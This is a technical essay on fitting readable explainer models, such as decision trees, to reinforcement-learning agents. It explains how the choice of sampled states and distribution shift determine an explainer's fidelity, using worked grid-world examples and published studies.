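# Sampling an Agent's States to Train an Explainer Model, and the Distribution Shift That Results

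## What an explainer model is and how it is trained on an agent's outputs

An explainer model is a simple, readable model that imitates a system too complicated to read directly. Here, that system is an agent, a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Most modern agents choose with a neural network, and a person can't tell from the network's numerical weights why the agent chose a particular action. Researchers therefore collect examples of what the agent does and fit a simpler model to them, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a linear formula. Many researchers call this model a surrogate.

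The method developed in explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to explain agents that learned their behaviour from rewards. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) classes trees and extracted rules as "model-level" explanations. Other methods in the survey identify the pixels, moments in a run or training examples that mattered most. A model-level explanation is more ambitious because it stands in for the agent's whole way of acting. How far it can be trusted depends on which examples were used to build it.

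### A robot in four rooms

Four Rooms is a standard toy environment, a square grid that walls divide into four connected rooms. The version in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) is 11 by 11 and has 104 cells an agent can stand in. Our example is a robot in a grid of that size, with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom. Walls along column 6 and row 6 form four 5-by-5 rooms, with doorways at the (column, row) positions (6,3), (9,6), (6,9) and (3,6). The robot starts at (1,3), the goal is at (11,9), and each move takes it one cell up, down, left or right.

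The environment is everything the robot acts in, including the rule that moving into a wall has no effect. A state is everything about the situation at one step that affects what happens next. As long as the doorways and the goal don't move, the state is just the robot's cell. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning distinguishes the state from the observation, which may leave out part of the state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, or for setting the probability of each action. A rollout is the sequence of states and actions recorded in one run.

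Suppose the robot has learned a sensible policy. In each room, it lines up with the doorway that leads towards the goal and goes through. From the starting room, that doorway is the one at (6,3). In the last room, it lines up with the goal's row and then moves right. A rollout from the start has eight moves right, six up and two right, so it records an action in each of 16 different states.

### The four steps

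To train an explainer on this robot, a researcher would:

1. draw states, most simply by running the agent and keeping the states it passes through;
2. record the agent's output in each one, which becomes that state's label;
3. fit a readable model that takes a state and returns the label;
4. report how often model and agent agree, preferably on states held back from the fitting.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) follow this recipe almost exactly in *ReShap*. They ran trained agents for 1,000 episodes in each of several video games, stored every visited state with the agent's action, and fitted decision trees and two kinds of linear model to the pairs. For the Atari games, they first compressed the screen images into 16 numbers. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did the same for simulated drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, with 100,000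 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and another 20,000 pairs for the final score. Step 1 can vary. In the general version that Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) set out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, the explainer may choose the actions in later rounds while the agent still supplies the labels.

From the robot's 16 labelled states, a tree-fitting program might return this:

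```
if column ≤ 8:            move right
otherwise, if row ≤ 8:    move up
otherwise:                move right
```

A person reads the tree from the top and stops at the first line that applies. In cell (4,3) the column is 4, so the answer is "right". In cell (9,5) the first line doesn't apply but the second does, so the answer is "up". The tree amounts to "go right to column 9, go up to row 9, go right again", and it matches the robot's action in all 16 states.

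Trees for real agents are seldom this easy to read. Qian and colleagues trace one decision of their Ms. Pac-Man tree through three checks: feature 13 is 6.81, above a threshold of 0.81; feature 7 is 0.00, below 1.97; and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08. The resulting action is number 7. The checks are easy to follow, but the features come from an image-processing network and have no names, so the reader learns little about the game. Size is another obstacle. Farooq and Iqbal, whose trees have about 1,800 branching points each, suggest that auditors pull out the 8 to 15 that lead to likely collisions.

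### Fidelity, and the distribution behind it

A policy determines how often each state comes up. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, write this down for a run of $T$ steps from a fixed start $s_0$. Let $P(s',a,s)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s'$ leads to state $s$. Then

$$d_0(s)=\mathbb{1}[s=s_0],\qquad d_t(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s',\pi(s'),s)\,d_{t-1}(s'),\qquad d_\pi(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}d_t(s).$$

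The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So $d_t$ gives the chance of being in each state at step $t$. The state distribution that the policy induces, $d_\pi$, averages those chances over the run. For the robot, $d_\pi$ is 1/16 on each state of its route and 0 everywhere else.

Fidelity is the share of states in which explainer $e$ and agent $\pi$ give the same output. Since "share of states" means nothing until someone fixes how much each state counts, the definition needs a distribution $D$:

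$$F_D(e,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\,\mathbb{1}[e(s)=\pi(s)]=\sum_s D(s)\,\mathbb{1}[e(s)=\pi(s)].$$

Researchers estimate it by counting matches in a finite sample from $D$. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, exact matches are rare, and *ORCAID* (2026) reports the mean squared error between the two outputs.

The choice of $D$ can change the result greatly. Under $d_\pi$, the three-line tree has a fidelity of 100%. Under a uniform distribution over the 103 cells other than the goal, its fidelity is 37%, because the tree and the robot agree in only 38 of them. In the top row of the starting room, for example, the tree outputs "right", which ends against a wall, while the robot would go down to row 3 and use the doorway. Both figures are correct, but they measure the tree's agreement with the robot over different distributions of states.

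The central question in Bewley's (2020) *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* is which dataset to use when computing fidelity. His options are the states the agent visits, the states the explainer would visit if it were in control, and states chosen because they matter to the person asking. These three datasets generally give different fidelity scores.

Fidelity is also different from performance on the task. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes accuracy, which compares a readable model of any kind with the truth, from fidelity, which compares it with the black box. Qian and colleagues tested two explainers on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Their tree agreed with one agent in 78.0% of states and their logistic regression in 73.0%, but when each flew the craft, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's reward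 and the regression 198.4%. They conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for someone who wants to replace the agent, but if the goal is to understand it, Bewley seems right that an explainer that outperforms its agent is a bad result, because it can hide the agent's weaknesses.

High fidelity can also be uninformative. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* took the same action throughout its rollouts, so every explainer matched it trivially.

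Distribution shift is a difference between how often each state appears in the explainer's training set (the sampling distribution) and how often it arises where the agent is in use (the deployment distribution). Fidelity can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. Between the robot's route and a uniformly random cell, that distance is 87/103, so fidelity could fall by as much as 84 percentage points. Testing on held-out states doesn't reveal the problem if those states come from the same rollouts as the training data. Farooq and Iqbal placed their drones uniformly at random, and they state that their safety results do not cover drones that start in a cluster or next to the boundary.

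### Why the states have to be a sample, and never a neutral one

With 104 cells, a researcher could skip sampling and query the robot in every cell, but this becomes impractical after small changes to the toy. If each doorway can sit at any of five places along its stretch of wall, and the goal and the robot can occupy any two different cells, the toy has 625 × 104 × 103 states, about 6.7 million. For one pair of drones on a 20-by-20 grid, Farooq and Iqbal count roughly 8.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations of the variables in their model. Their checking software narrowed these to about 160,000 that can occur, but it used a simplified model built from the finished tree, so the researchers had to sample states before they could list any.

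One usually can't calculate $d_\pi$ from the formula either, because it requires the transition probabilities $P$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that when the environment's dynamics are unknown and complex, the only way to sample from $d_\pi$ is to run the policy and observe which states it visits.

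The actions a policy chooses determine which states it visits. The trained robot never enters the upper-left room. A robot that moved at random would, in a short run, mostly stay in its starting room and rarely reach the goal. The states recorded from either robot would therefore be a biased sample of the grid.

A related experiment shows the same effect at a larger scale. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) compares two surrogate models of an environment, a fluid heated from below, rather than of an agent. The first learned from random control actions, which seldom produce the two-cell flow pattern that emerges as a controller improves, and it could not predict that pattern. The second learned from the actions of a controller in training. It could predict the two-cell pattern but did worse on the four-cell pattern in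 which every run begins, for which it had little data. Cheng and colleagues similarly report that methods that rank the importance of states from runs collected in advance are of little use for states missing from those runs.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sort the possible states by how an agent could end up in them, using a small probability threshold, α.

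- On-policy states are those the agent encounters with probability above α when it follows its own policy from a permitted start. The robot has 16, plus the goal.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach with probability above α, but this agent's policy does not. The remaining 87 cells are off-policy. The robot could walk into the upper-left room; it just never does.
- Unreachable states are valid situations that no policy can bring about in the unmodified environment. If the doorway at (6,3) were at (6,4), or the goal were in another room, the robot would face a state that no sequence of moves can produce, since moving does not shift doorways or goals.

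Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) treat Four Rooms similarly in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. The doorway and goal positions are set when an episode begins, and they are part of the state because they affect what happens next. A map can also contain unreachable cells even if no one has edited it. In Witty and colleagues' grid, every move includes a step to the right, so the corners to the left of the wall's far side, or above and below the start, can be permanently unreachable.

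A state is unreachable only relative to one environment and its starting points, so an agent may still encounter it in deployment if the environment changes, such as when a building gets a new door. Witty and colleagues count only states for which the environment's rules are defined, which excludes a screen of random pixels in a video game. Small edits within those limits can have large effects. In their tests, altering a single line segment at the start of a game cut an agent's score by an order of magnitude.

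The threshold α also needs to be chosen with care. If a situation arises in one run out of 10,000, a researcher who records 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but an agent that completes a million runs in service will meet it about a hundred times. Rollouts of the agent therefore supply its common on-policy states and may miss the rare ones. Collecting off-policy states requires someone or something other than the agent to choose the actions, or a different starting point, and collecting unreachable states requires changing the environment.

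### What people use explainers for

The simplest use of an explainer model is to find out what an agent does. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to an agent that switches connections in an electricity grid. From the tree, they could describe the agent's dominant behaviour as a few checks on how substations are configured, which lead to two switching actions. This makes the agent easier to understand, but the tree picked the agent's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states.

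Software can prove properties of a decision tree far more easily than of a neural network. Bastani and colleagues used this to check a tree that plays a simplified version of Pong. Their checker found a situation in which the tree would lose. After they lengthened the paddle slightly, they could prove that the tree never loses. The proof covers the system in use because the tree itself plays the game.

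If the network still controls the agent, the proof about the tree must be extended to the network. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound in which the network's probability of an accident is at most the tree's probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement between the two. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 4.2, so the bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. They instead simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them, compared with 0.3% for the tree.

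People also want to predict an agent. Kohler and colleagues base their measures of readability on "simulatability", which is roughly how easily a person can follow the model to work out the action from the state. Qian and colleagues had 50 participants do this with a Ms. Pac-Man tree, but scored the answers against the tree's output, so the test shows whether people can read the explainer. Whether they can then predict the agent depends on the explainer's fidelity in the states they care about.

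Finally, an explainer can inform the decision whether to deploy an agent. *TripleTree* (2020), which fits a tree to an agent's recorded behaviour, lists validating safety-critical systems among its purposes and notes that the approach works even where access to the agent's internals is impractical or restricted. Bewley sees the explainer in this role as a scientific instrument for exposing an agent's flaws and biases. For this decision, the explainer must be faithful under the deployment distribution, but the agent has not yet been deployed.

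## Deciding which states the explanation must cover

An explainer's faithfulness can only be judged over a specified distribution of states. Two people can disagree about whether the same explainer is good enough and both be right, because one wants to describe what the agent normally does and the other is deciding whether to deploy it somewhere new, where it may encounter different states.

Researchers often decide only by default which states an explanation must cover. Qian and colleagues report a single agreement figure for each combination of game, training algorithm and explainer, calculated on the states the agent happened to visit. One Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action in every state it visited, so an explainer's perfect agreement with it is almost no evidence of what the agent would do in other states.

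### One explainer, three scores

Suppose a delivery robot spends 95% of its steps in empty corridors (region A), 4% in crowded corridors (region B) and 1% at blocked doors (region C). An explainer matches the robot in 99% of states in A, 70% in B and 20% in C. On the robot's own states, its fidelity is

$$0.95\times 0.99+0.04\times 0.70+0.01\times 0.20\approx 0.97.$$

The owners plan to move the robot to a busier building, where they expect a 60/25/15 split. If agreement within each region stays the same, fidelity there will be

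$$0.60\times 0.99+0.25\times 0.70+0.15\times 0.20\approx 0.80.$$

If every region counts equally, it is 0.63. The robot and the explainer are identical in all three calculations.

The weights also affect which explainer a researcher ends up with, because a fitting program favors the changes that raise the score most. On the robot's own states, eliminating the remaining 1% error rate in A (empty corridors) would add 0.0095 to fidelity, while eliminating every error in C (blocked doors) would add only 0.008. The program would therefore favor perfecting its predictions for empty corridors over learning anything about blocked doors. With the busier building's weights, the same two improvements would add 0.006 and 0.12, making the improvement in C worth twenty times as much as the one in A.

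### What each purpose calls for

The natural choice for describing the agent's usual behaviour is $d_\pi$, the distribution of states that the agent's own policy produces. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train a model that outputs Shapley values, numbers that divide the credit for an action among the features of the state. The model is guaranteed to be able to recover the exact values only for states the agent visits with positive probability, but a description of normal behaviour needs only those states. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the same choice, though it studied surrogates of simulators rather than of agents. It found that states from agents' runs gave better surrogates than states spread evenly over the whole space, but the advantage was less clear in small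 environments.

Counting by steps can still give a misleading picture of what is usual. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* that an agent that is good at swinging a pendulum upright does it quickly and then holds it there for the rest of the run. Most of the recorded states are therefore nearly identical, and they far outnumber the few that show how the pendulum got up. Explaining the swing requires giving those few more weight. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) emphasised the opening moments of each run so that its tree could cope with instability in the first two seconds.

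If the explainer will replace the agent, the explanation must cover the states the explainer will reach once it is in control. These can differ from the agent's states, since a small mistake may take the explainer somewhere the agent never goes. Engelhardt and colleagues note that successful agents learn to avoid unfavourable regions, so their runs contain no examples of the right action there, and a tree trained on those runs will probably choose badly if it enters one.

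Deciding which states to cover is harder when several agents interact. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, simulated 17 language-model agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read a text description of where the others were and chose to advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 model calls, so the researchers tried to replace the language model with surrogates, one for each of three ways of writing the description. All three surrogates passed the accuracy criteria on constructed held-out inputs, but only one had training data that adequately covered the states that interacting agents reach. A revised version of that surrogate predicted new runs better on average, though not on every measure. The researchers stopped work on the other two before that test. A good score on constructed inputs is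 therefore weak evidence that a surrogate can replace the model.

Someone who wants to predict the agent under new conditions needs the deployment distribution, which usually has to be forecast. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) observe in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* that an explainer fitted to one distribution is guaranteed to match the model well only on that distribution, and that many of the model faults people hope to find with explainers appear only when the distribution changes. For example, a medical model may treat asthma as a sign that a patient is unlikely to die of pneumonia, a relationship that may not hold for other patients. They add that people often don't know in advance which shifts will matter. One sensible response is to publish the explainer's fidelity for separate regions of the state space, so that anyone with a different forecast can weight the regions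 themselves.

An average of any kind can mislead in a search for rare failures. If every serious failure of the delivery robot happens at a blocked door, the figure to look at is the explainer's fidelity there, which is 0.20. The explainer is wrong in four out of five of those states, despite its 97% fidelity on the robot's own states. The search also needs states close to failure, which a competent agent seldom enters. *Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* got some by adding random noise to the agent's actions during recording.

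### What can change between sampling and deployment

The forecast for the busier building changed only how often each region comes up. Deployment can also change what the agent does within a region, in which case the figures 0.99, 0.70 and 0.20 are out of date too. The taxonomy that Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* helps to tell these cases apart. In one step of interaction, the environment is in state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes action $a$, and the environment moves to state $s'$ and returns a reward $r$. The probability of the whole step is

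$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

$p(s)$ is a separate factor only at the start of a run, where it gives the starting states. After that, the previous step determines the state. Each of the five factors can change, alone or with others. If the Four Rooms robot has finished learning, the definitions imply the following.

| What changes | Example | Which cells the robot visits | What it does in a given cell |
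|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | It starts in the upper-left room | Change | Same |
| Transition dynamics | A slippery floor sometimes carries it sideways | Change | Same |
| Observations | Its position sensor reads one column too high | Change, through its actions | Changes |
| Policy implementation | Engineers round the network's numbers to suit a cheaper chip | Change if its actions do | May change |
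| Rewards | Reaching the goal pays half as much | Same | Same |

Rewards matter only if the robot keeps learning, because then its policy, and later its route, may change.

On the slippery floor, the robot might slide from cell (4,3) to (4,4). From there it would step back down to row 3, as it would have before the floor became slippery, but the three-line tree from the previous section outputs "right". The tree is wrong because nobody sampled that cell. The labels the researcher collected earlier are still correct, and the remedy is to collect more labels or weight them differently.

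The faulty sensor causes a different problem. When the robot reaches (8,3), the sensor reads (9,3), so the robot turns up one column early, gets to (8,5) and pushes against the wall for the rest of the run. A tree that takes the true cell as its input outputs "right" at (8,5), which differs from the robot's action at every remaining step. The label for that cell is out of date, and the researcher must query the robot again with the faulty sensor in place. But if the tree takes the sensor reading as its input, as the robot does, it also outputs "up" and matches the robot. So whether a change in observations makes an explainer wrong depends on what the explainer takes as input.

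Wibowo and colleagues use "distributional shift" only for a change in one of the five factors. They treat a mismatch between recorded data and the states a policy later visits as a consequence of something else or as a problem of data coverage. The broader definition in the previous section also includes bad sampling from an environment that never changes. The broader definition is more useful for explainers because bad sampling alone can produce a misleading score, though the narrower one is better for working out what to do about it.

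Comparing logs of an agent's observations can also miss a shift. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera is mirrored. The initial observation is "left" 70% of the time in both periods, but in the second period the agent sees "left" when it is on the right.

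Evidence about one kind of change may not carry over to another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published tests of controllers for a simulated robot hand. The success rate of one method, PIE-G, fell about 30% below its training level under severe colour changes and about 81% below it under a severe change of camera view. These figures measure the agent's performance, and an explainer's fidelity may not fall by the same amount. Still, someone who reports that an explainer holds up "under distribution shift" should say which of the five factors changed, and by how much. None of the robustness studies mapped by Wibowo and colleagues tested a change in observations or in policy implementation, the two changes that can make existing labels wrong for an agent that has stopped learning.

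### States that cannot arise

A slippery floor takes the robot into cells it could have reached anyway, but moving a doorway creates states that were unreachable before. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should take account of such states. It helps to set aside meaningless inputs. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates these (a person with a negative number of pets) from unrealistic inputs (a person with five million pets) and from realistic ones that are missing from the data. A doorway one cell further up the wall is a sensible input, unlike a robot in column −2, which is meaningless.

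The practical argument against covering impossible states is that an explainer must stay small to be readable. When Farooq and Iqbal let their drone trees grow from 15 levels to 20, the number of branching points more than doubled, to about 4,200 per drone. Any branch that deals with impossible states either makes the tree larger or takes the place of a branch about real ones. Engelhardt and colleagues encountered impossible states when they drew states at random from a box around the ones their agents had visited. In their pendulum task, the state includes the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, and two numbers drawn at random seldom belong to the same angle. They fixed that case by drawing the angle itself, but warn that less obvious constraints in other tasks could lead to queries at impossible states and so to worse trees.

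It is unclear how much harm comes from including impossible states. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* reports the tree depth needed to solve each of seven control tasks. These depths added up to 35 with the box method, 37 with ordinary rollouts, and 18 with a third method that used states from the tree's own runs. The box method supplied useful reachable states along with any impossible ones, so the comparison can't isolate the harm done by the impossible states.

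A deeper objection is that the labels themselves may be worthless. This has been debated most over Shapley values. Calculating them requires estimating what a model would output if some features were unknown. A common method fills in those features with values from other data points, which can produce impossible combinations. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem, since nobody trained the model on such inputs. In their test on artificial data, unusual points differed from the rest in exactly five of 20 features, and a detector found these points with 100% accuracy. When the explanations used impossible combinations, about a quarter failed to rank those five features highest at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Explanations that used only realistic combinations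 failed far less often.

The opposing argument is that real states may not show which features the agent uses. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a vehicle that follows the direction on road signs and ignores the distance printed beside it. Suppose half of the signs point right, and only the sign at the first junction shows 10 miles. Among signs that exist, either "right" or "10 miles" is enough to predict the turn at that junction, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.25. If the researcher instead pairs directions and distances freely, direction gets 0.5 and distance gets zero, which matches how the vehicle decides. A decision tree that checks for "10 miles" would also predict the turn at that junction perfectly, and the researcher could find the mistake only by testing the tree on a sign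 that doesn't exist.

Forced, impossible combinations help to show which features a model uses directly, but they can miss information that the model gets indirectly. Frye and colleagues retrained an income-prediction model to suppress its dependence on sex. It still made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, yet the Shapley value for sex, calculated with impossible combinations, fell to zero. A model can recover information about sex from other features that correlate with it.

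*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between the two approaches depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends forced inputs for debugging and for finding mechanisms, and realistic ones for measuring what is predictive in the observed data. That seems right for explainers of agents as well. The garbage objection is strong when the aim is to describe normal behaviour, but much weaker when the environment may change, because users then need to know about odd behaviour in unfamiliar states. Witty and colleagues' agent mostly stood still after they filled in a few line segments before a game began, or moved the player's starting position. They recommend basing such edits on the variation expected in deployment. They also point out that changing one thing at a time shows what caused the failure, which is hard to work out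 from off-policy states that differ in several ways.

The objection about limited room applies much less to testing an explainer than to fitting one. A researcher can compare the tree with the vehicle on a few invented road signs without adding branches, and report the result separately from fidelity on real signs. If the vehicle will stay on the same roads, a tree that checks the distance will predict its turns well enough. If the vehicle will drive in a new city where signs pair directions and distances differently, those signs belong in the deployment distribution, and the tree should match the vehicle on them.

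## Ways of drawing states, and what each one misses

Once a researcher knows which states an explanation should cover, they need a way to produce them. The states can come from the agent, a random number generator or a person using a joystick, and each source gives the explainer's training set a different distribution.

### The agent's own rollouts

Most researchers start by running the agent and recording every state, which is easy and yields only states that really occur. However, the recording overrepresents some states. Consecutive frames of a video game may differ by only a few pixels, so a slow stretch of play adds hundreds of nearly identical examples. Early steps also appear more often than late ones because some runs end early, and *ORCAID* notes that rollouts visit some regions, such as the area near the starting state, far more often than others.

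Long waits cause a similar problem, as with the simulated pendulum in the previous section. In *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024) used a real pendulum, a metre-long rod hinged to a cart. The agent first got the rod upright after a median of 151 steps and spent most of the remaining 849 balancing it. Trees trained on whole episodes couldn't swing the rod up. After extensive trials, the researchers kept only the first 350 steps of each episode, which raised the share of swing-up steps from about 15% to about 43%. But if the rod fell at step 600, the shortened data would contain neither the fall nor the recovery.

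A good agent also makes few mistakes, so its rollouts contain few of the states that follow one. The pendulum researchers left even fewer by discarding eight of their 100 recorded episodes, two in which the rod never settled upright and six with unusual scores. This raised the average score from 7,139 to 7,469. Discarding them makes sense if the goal is a tree that controls the pendulum, but those eight episodes were probably the most useful ones for learning how the agent fails. Trees trained on the remaining 32,200 states rarely got the rod upright, and they matched the agent only after the researchers added states from the trees' own attempts.

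Even an agent that makes no mistakes may stay well away from the states where its decision would change. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) criticizes rules mined from rollouts for this reason. For example, if a driving agent always stays 40 metres behind the next car, its rollouts can't show how close it would get before braking.

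Finally, a few common actions can dominate the sample. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes research reports. In each complete run, the agent starts and ends the report once, expands the plan several times, and searches and writes many times. The 1,500 recorded runs contain about 100,000 actions, so about 1.5% of the actions are decisions to stop. An explainer that never predicted "stop" could still have a fidelity of about 98.5% on these runs, but it would not explain when the agent stops.

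### Why 10,000 steps are not 10,000 samples

Suppose a researcher estimates fidelity from 20 episodes of 500 steps each. For every step, let $X$ be 1 if the explainer and the agent agree and 0 otherwise, with variance $\sigma^2$. Steps from different episodes are independent, but two steps from the same episode have an average correlation of $\rho$, since an explainer that is wrong at one step is often wrong at the next. With $n$ steps in total and $m$ per episode, the variance of the estimated fidelity is

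$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr],\qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise estimate. Survey statisticians apply the same correction when they interview whole villages rather than unrelated individuals. The 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 196 independent samples if $\rho$ is 0.1, about 40 if it is 0.5, and 20, or one per episode, if it is 1. For an explainer whose true fidelity is 90%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

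Coverage is also worse, because anything the environment fixes at the start of an episode, such as the position of a doorway, is drawn only 20 times, however long the episodes last. If 5% of episodes have an unusual doorway, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 will. Recording many short runs from varied starts therefore helps more than extending a few long ones. The Four Rooms robot is an extreme case: it always starts in the same cell and takes the same route, so a thousand rollouts contain only 16 different states.

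Atari games have this problem because they begin the same way every time. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) fitted trees to agents in 13 games, after converting the screen into a list of objects with their positions, speeds and appearance. To vary the runs, they made the agent do nothing for a different number of moves at the start of each. They trained each tree on 25 runs, with delays of 0 to 24 moves, and tested it on five more, with delays of 25 to 29. Averaged over the games, the trees matched the agents in about 92% of states in the unseen runs, compared with 91% in cross-validation on the first 25. But in two visually complicated games the match fell sharply, from 88% to 68% in Demon Attack and from 74% to 58% in Boxing.

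Sieusahai and Guzdial conclude that the trees had learned a good general model of the agents' behaviour. The test seems too mild to support that, because the agent is still playing its own game after a slightly longer pause. In a second setting, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous move instead of carrying out the agent's choice, which makes runs diverge. Average cross-validated accuracy fell to 82%, and the researchers think the greater variety of states caused the drop. In Space Invaders, accuracy on unseen runs was 99.5% in the first setting and 65.3% in the second. The first figure was probably high in large part because the runs were so similar.

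### Random actions

A researcher can pick every action at random instead of letting the agent choose. This needs no second agent and quickly produces situations that a good agent avoids. But random play tends to stay near where it started, and it rarely reaches states that require a long series of correct moves.

The convection study from the first section shows that more data does not always solve this. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes 3,300 simulated runs of 400 steps each with random heating, and even those 1.3 million steps contained too few examples of the two-cell flow.

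New controllers then practised on the resulting surrogate, learning to reduce the Nusselt number, a measure of how much heat the fluid carries. Without control, it was 4.00. Controllers that practised on the random-action surrogate stopped improving at 3.31. Those that practised on a surrogate trained with a developing controller's actions reached 2.97, and those that practised in the full simulation reached 2.74. Both surrogates model the environment, not an agent, so this is only indirect evidence about explainers. But an explainer trained on states from random play would also miss these states, where a competent controller spends much of its time.

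### Random and chosen starts

A researcher can draw a state directly, without waiting for a run to reach it, by setting the simulator to that state or by giving the policy made-up inputs. In their earlier work on simulated tasks, Engelhardt and colleagues drew states from a box that bounded each feature of the state. To set the bounds, they took the feature's lowest and highest values in the agent's own runs and extended the range on each side by 1.5 times the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. They then queried the agent at 30,000 random points inside the box.

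In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent's policy was to accelerate to the right in one region of states, but no run ever entered that region. The box included it, so the trees learned that behaviour, and the shallow ones controlled the car badly. Engelhardt and colleagues call the labels from this region "wrong", which is fair if the tree will control the car, but they describe the agent correctly, since it would accelerate to the right there.

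Random draws also become wasteful as the number of features grows, which is why *ORCAID* rejects them. If an agent stays within half the range of each of 20 features, fewer than one in a million uniform draws land in the agent's usual region.

A researcher can search for informative starting states instead. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) run the agent from a set of starting positions and score each run on three things: how many different positions it visits, how much it differs from the other runs, and how sure the agent is of its actions. The scoring favours runs that differ from those already collected. The program keeps the best starts, then mutates and recombines them to produce the next set. The paper uses the runs as demonstrations for people to watch and doesn't train an explainer, but the starting states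 could be used to train one. They would over-represent odd behaviour by design, so their frequencies couldn't be used to judge which behaviour is common.

### Detours, human players and other agents: the Amidar study

In 2018, Witty and colleagues tested several ways of producing unfamiliar states in Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of line segments and earns points for covering each segment for the first time. Touching one of five enemies ends the game. The agent was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Since the game has a fixed start and no randomness, an agent that always makes the same choice in the same state plays an identical game every time, so its rollouts only provide the states from that one game.

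The researchers produced off-policy states in three ways. In each, the agent being tested took over after 100 to 900 steps of play, in increments of 100.

- **Random actions mid-run.** The agent played normally and then took 10 or 20 random actions.
- **Human starts.** Four people played 30 games each. The researchers randomly picked 75 recordings that lasted more than 1,000 steps and took nine states from each.
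- **Agent swaps.** Another trained agent played first. The five alternatives differed in the size or structure of their networks, or in how much they had explored during training.

Inserting random actions mid-run is the easiest method to set up, and it stays closest to the agent's usual states. In Four Rooms, a single random move inserted somewhere along the robot's route can add 26 cells to the 16 it normally visits. Labels from those cells would help a lot, because the three-line tree is wrong in 17 of them. But the method rarely reaches distant states. Four random moves in a row, starting at a randomly chosen step, have a 1 in 2,048 chance of taking the robot into the upper-left room. Longer sequences of random moves reach further, but in a game with enemies they may end the run before the agent regains control.

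People and other agents can reach states that are much further away because they play with a purpose, but that purpose also biases the sample. Witty and colleagues note that people may play for novelty or fun instead of points. They also took human states only from recordings of more than 1,000 steps, so states that lead to an early death are probably scarce in their sample. Agent swaps scale more easily but fail if the two agents play alike. Witty and colleagues chose alternative agents that they believed were different enough, but warn that such differences can be hard to measure.

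To produce unreachable states, they rebuilt the game so they could edit it before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments, or changed the player's starting position. Direct editing allows the most control of any method here, but it requires an editable simulator and covers only the changes the researcher thinks of.

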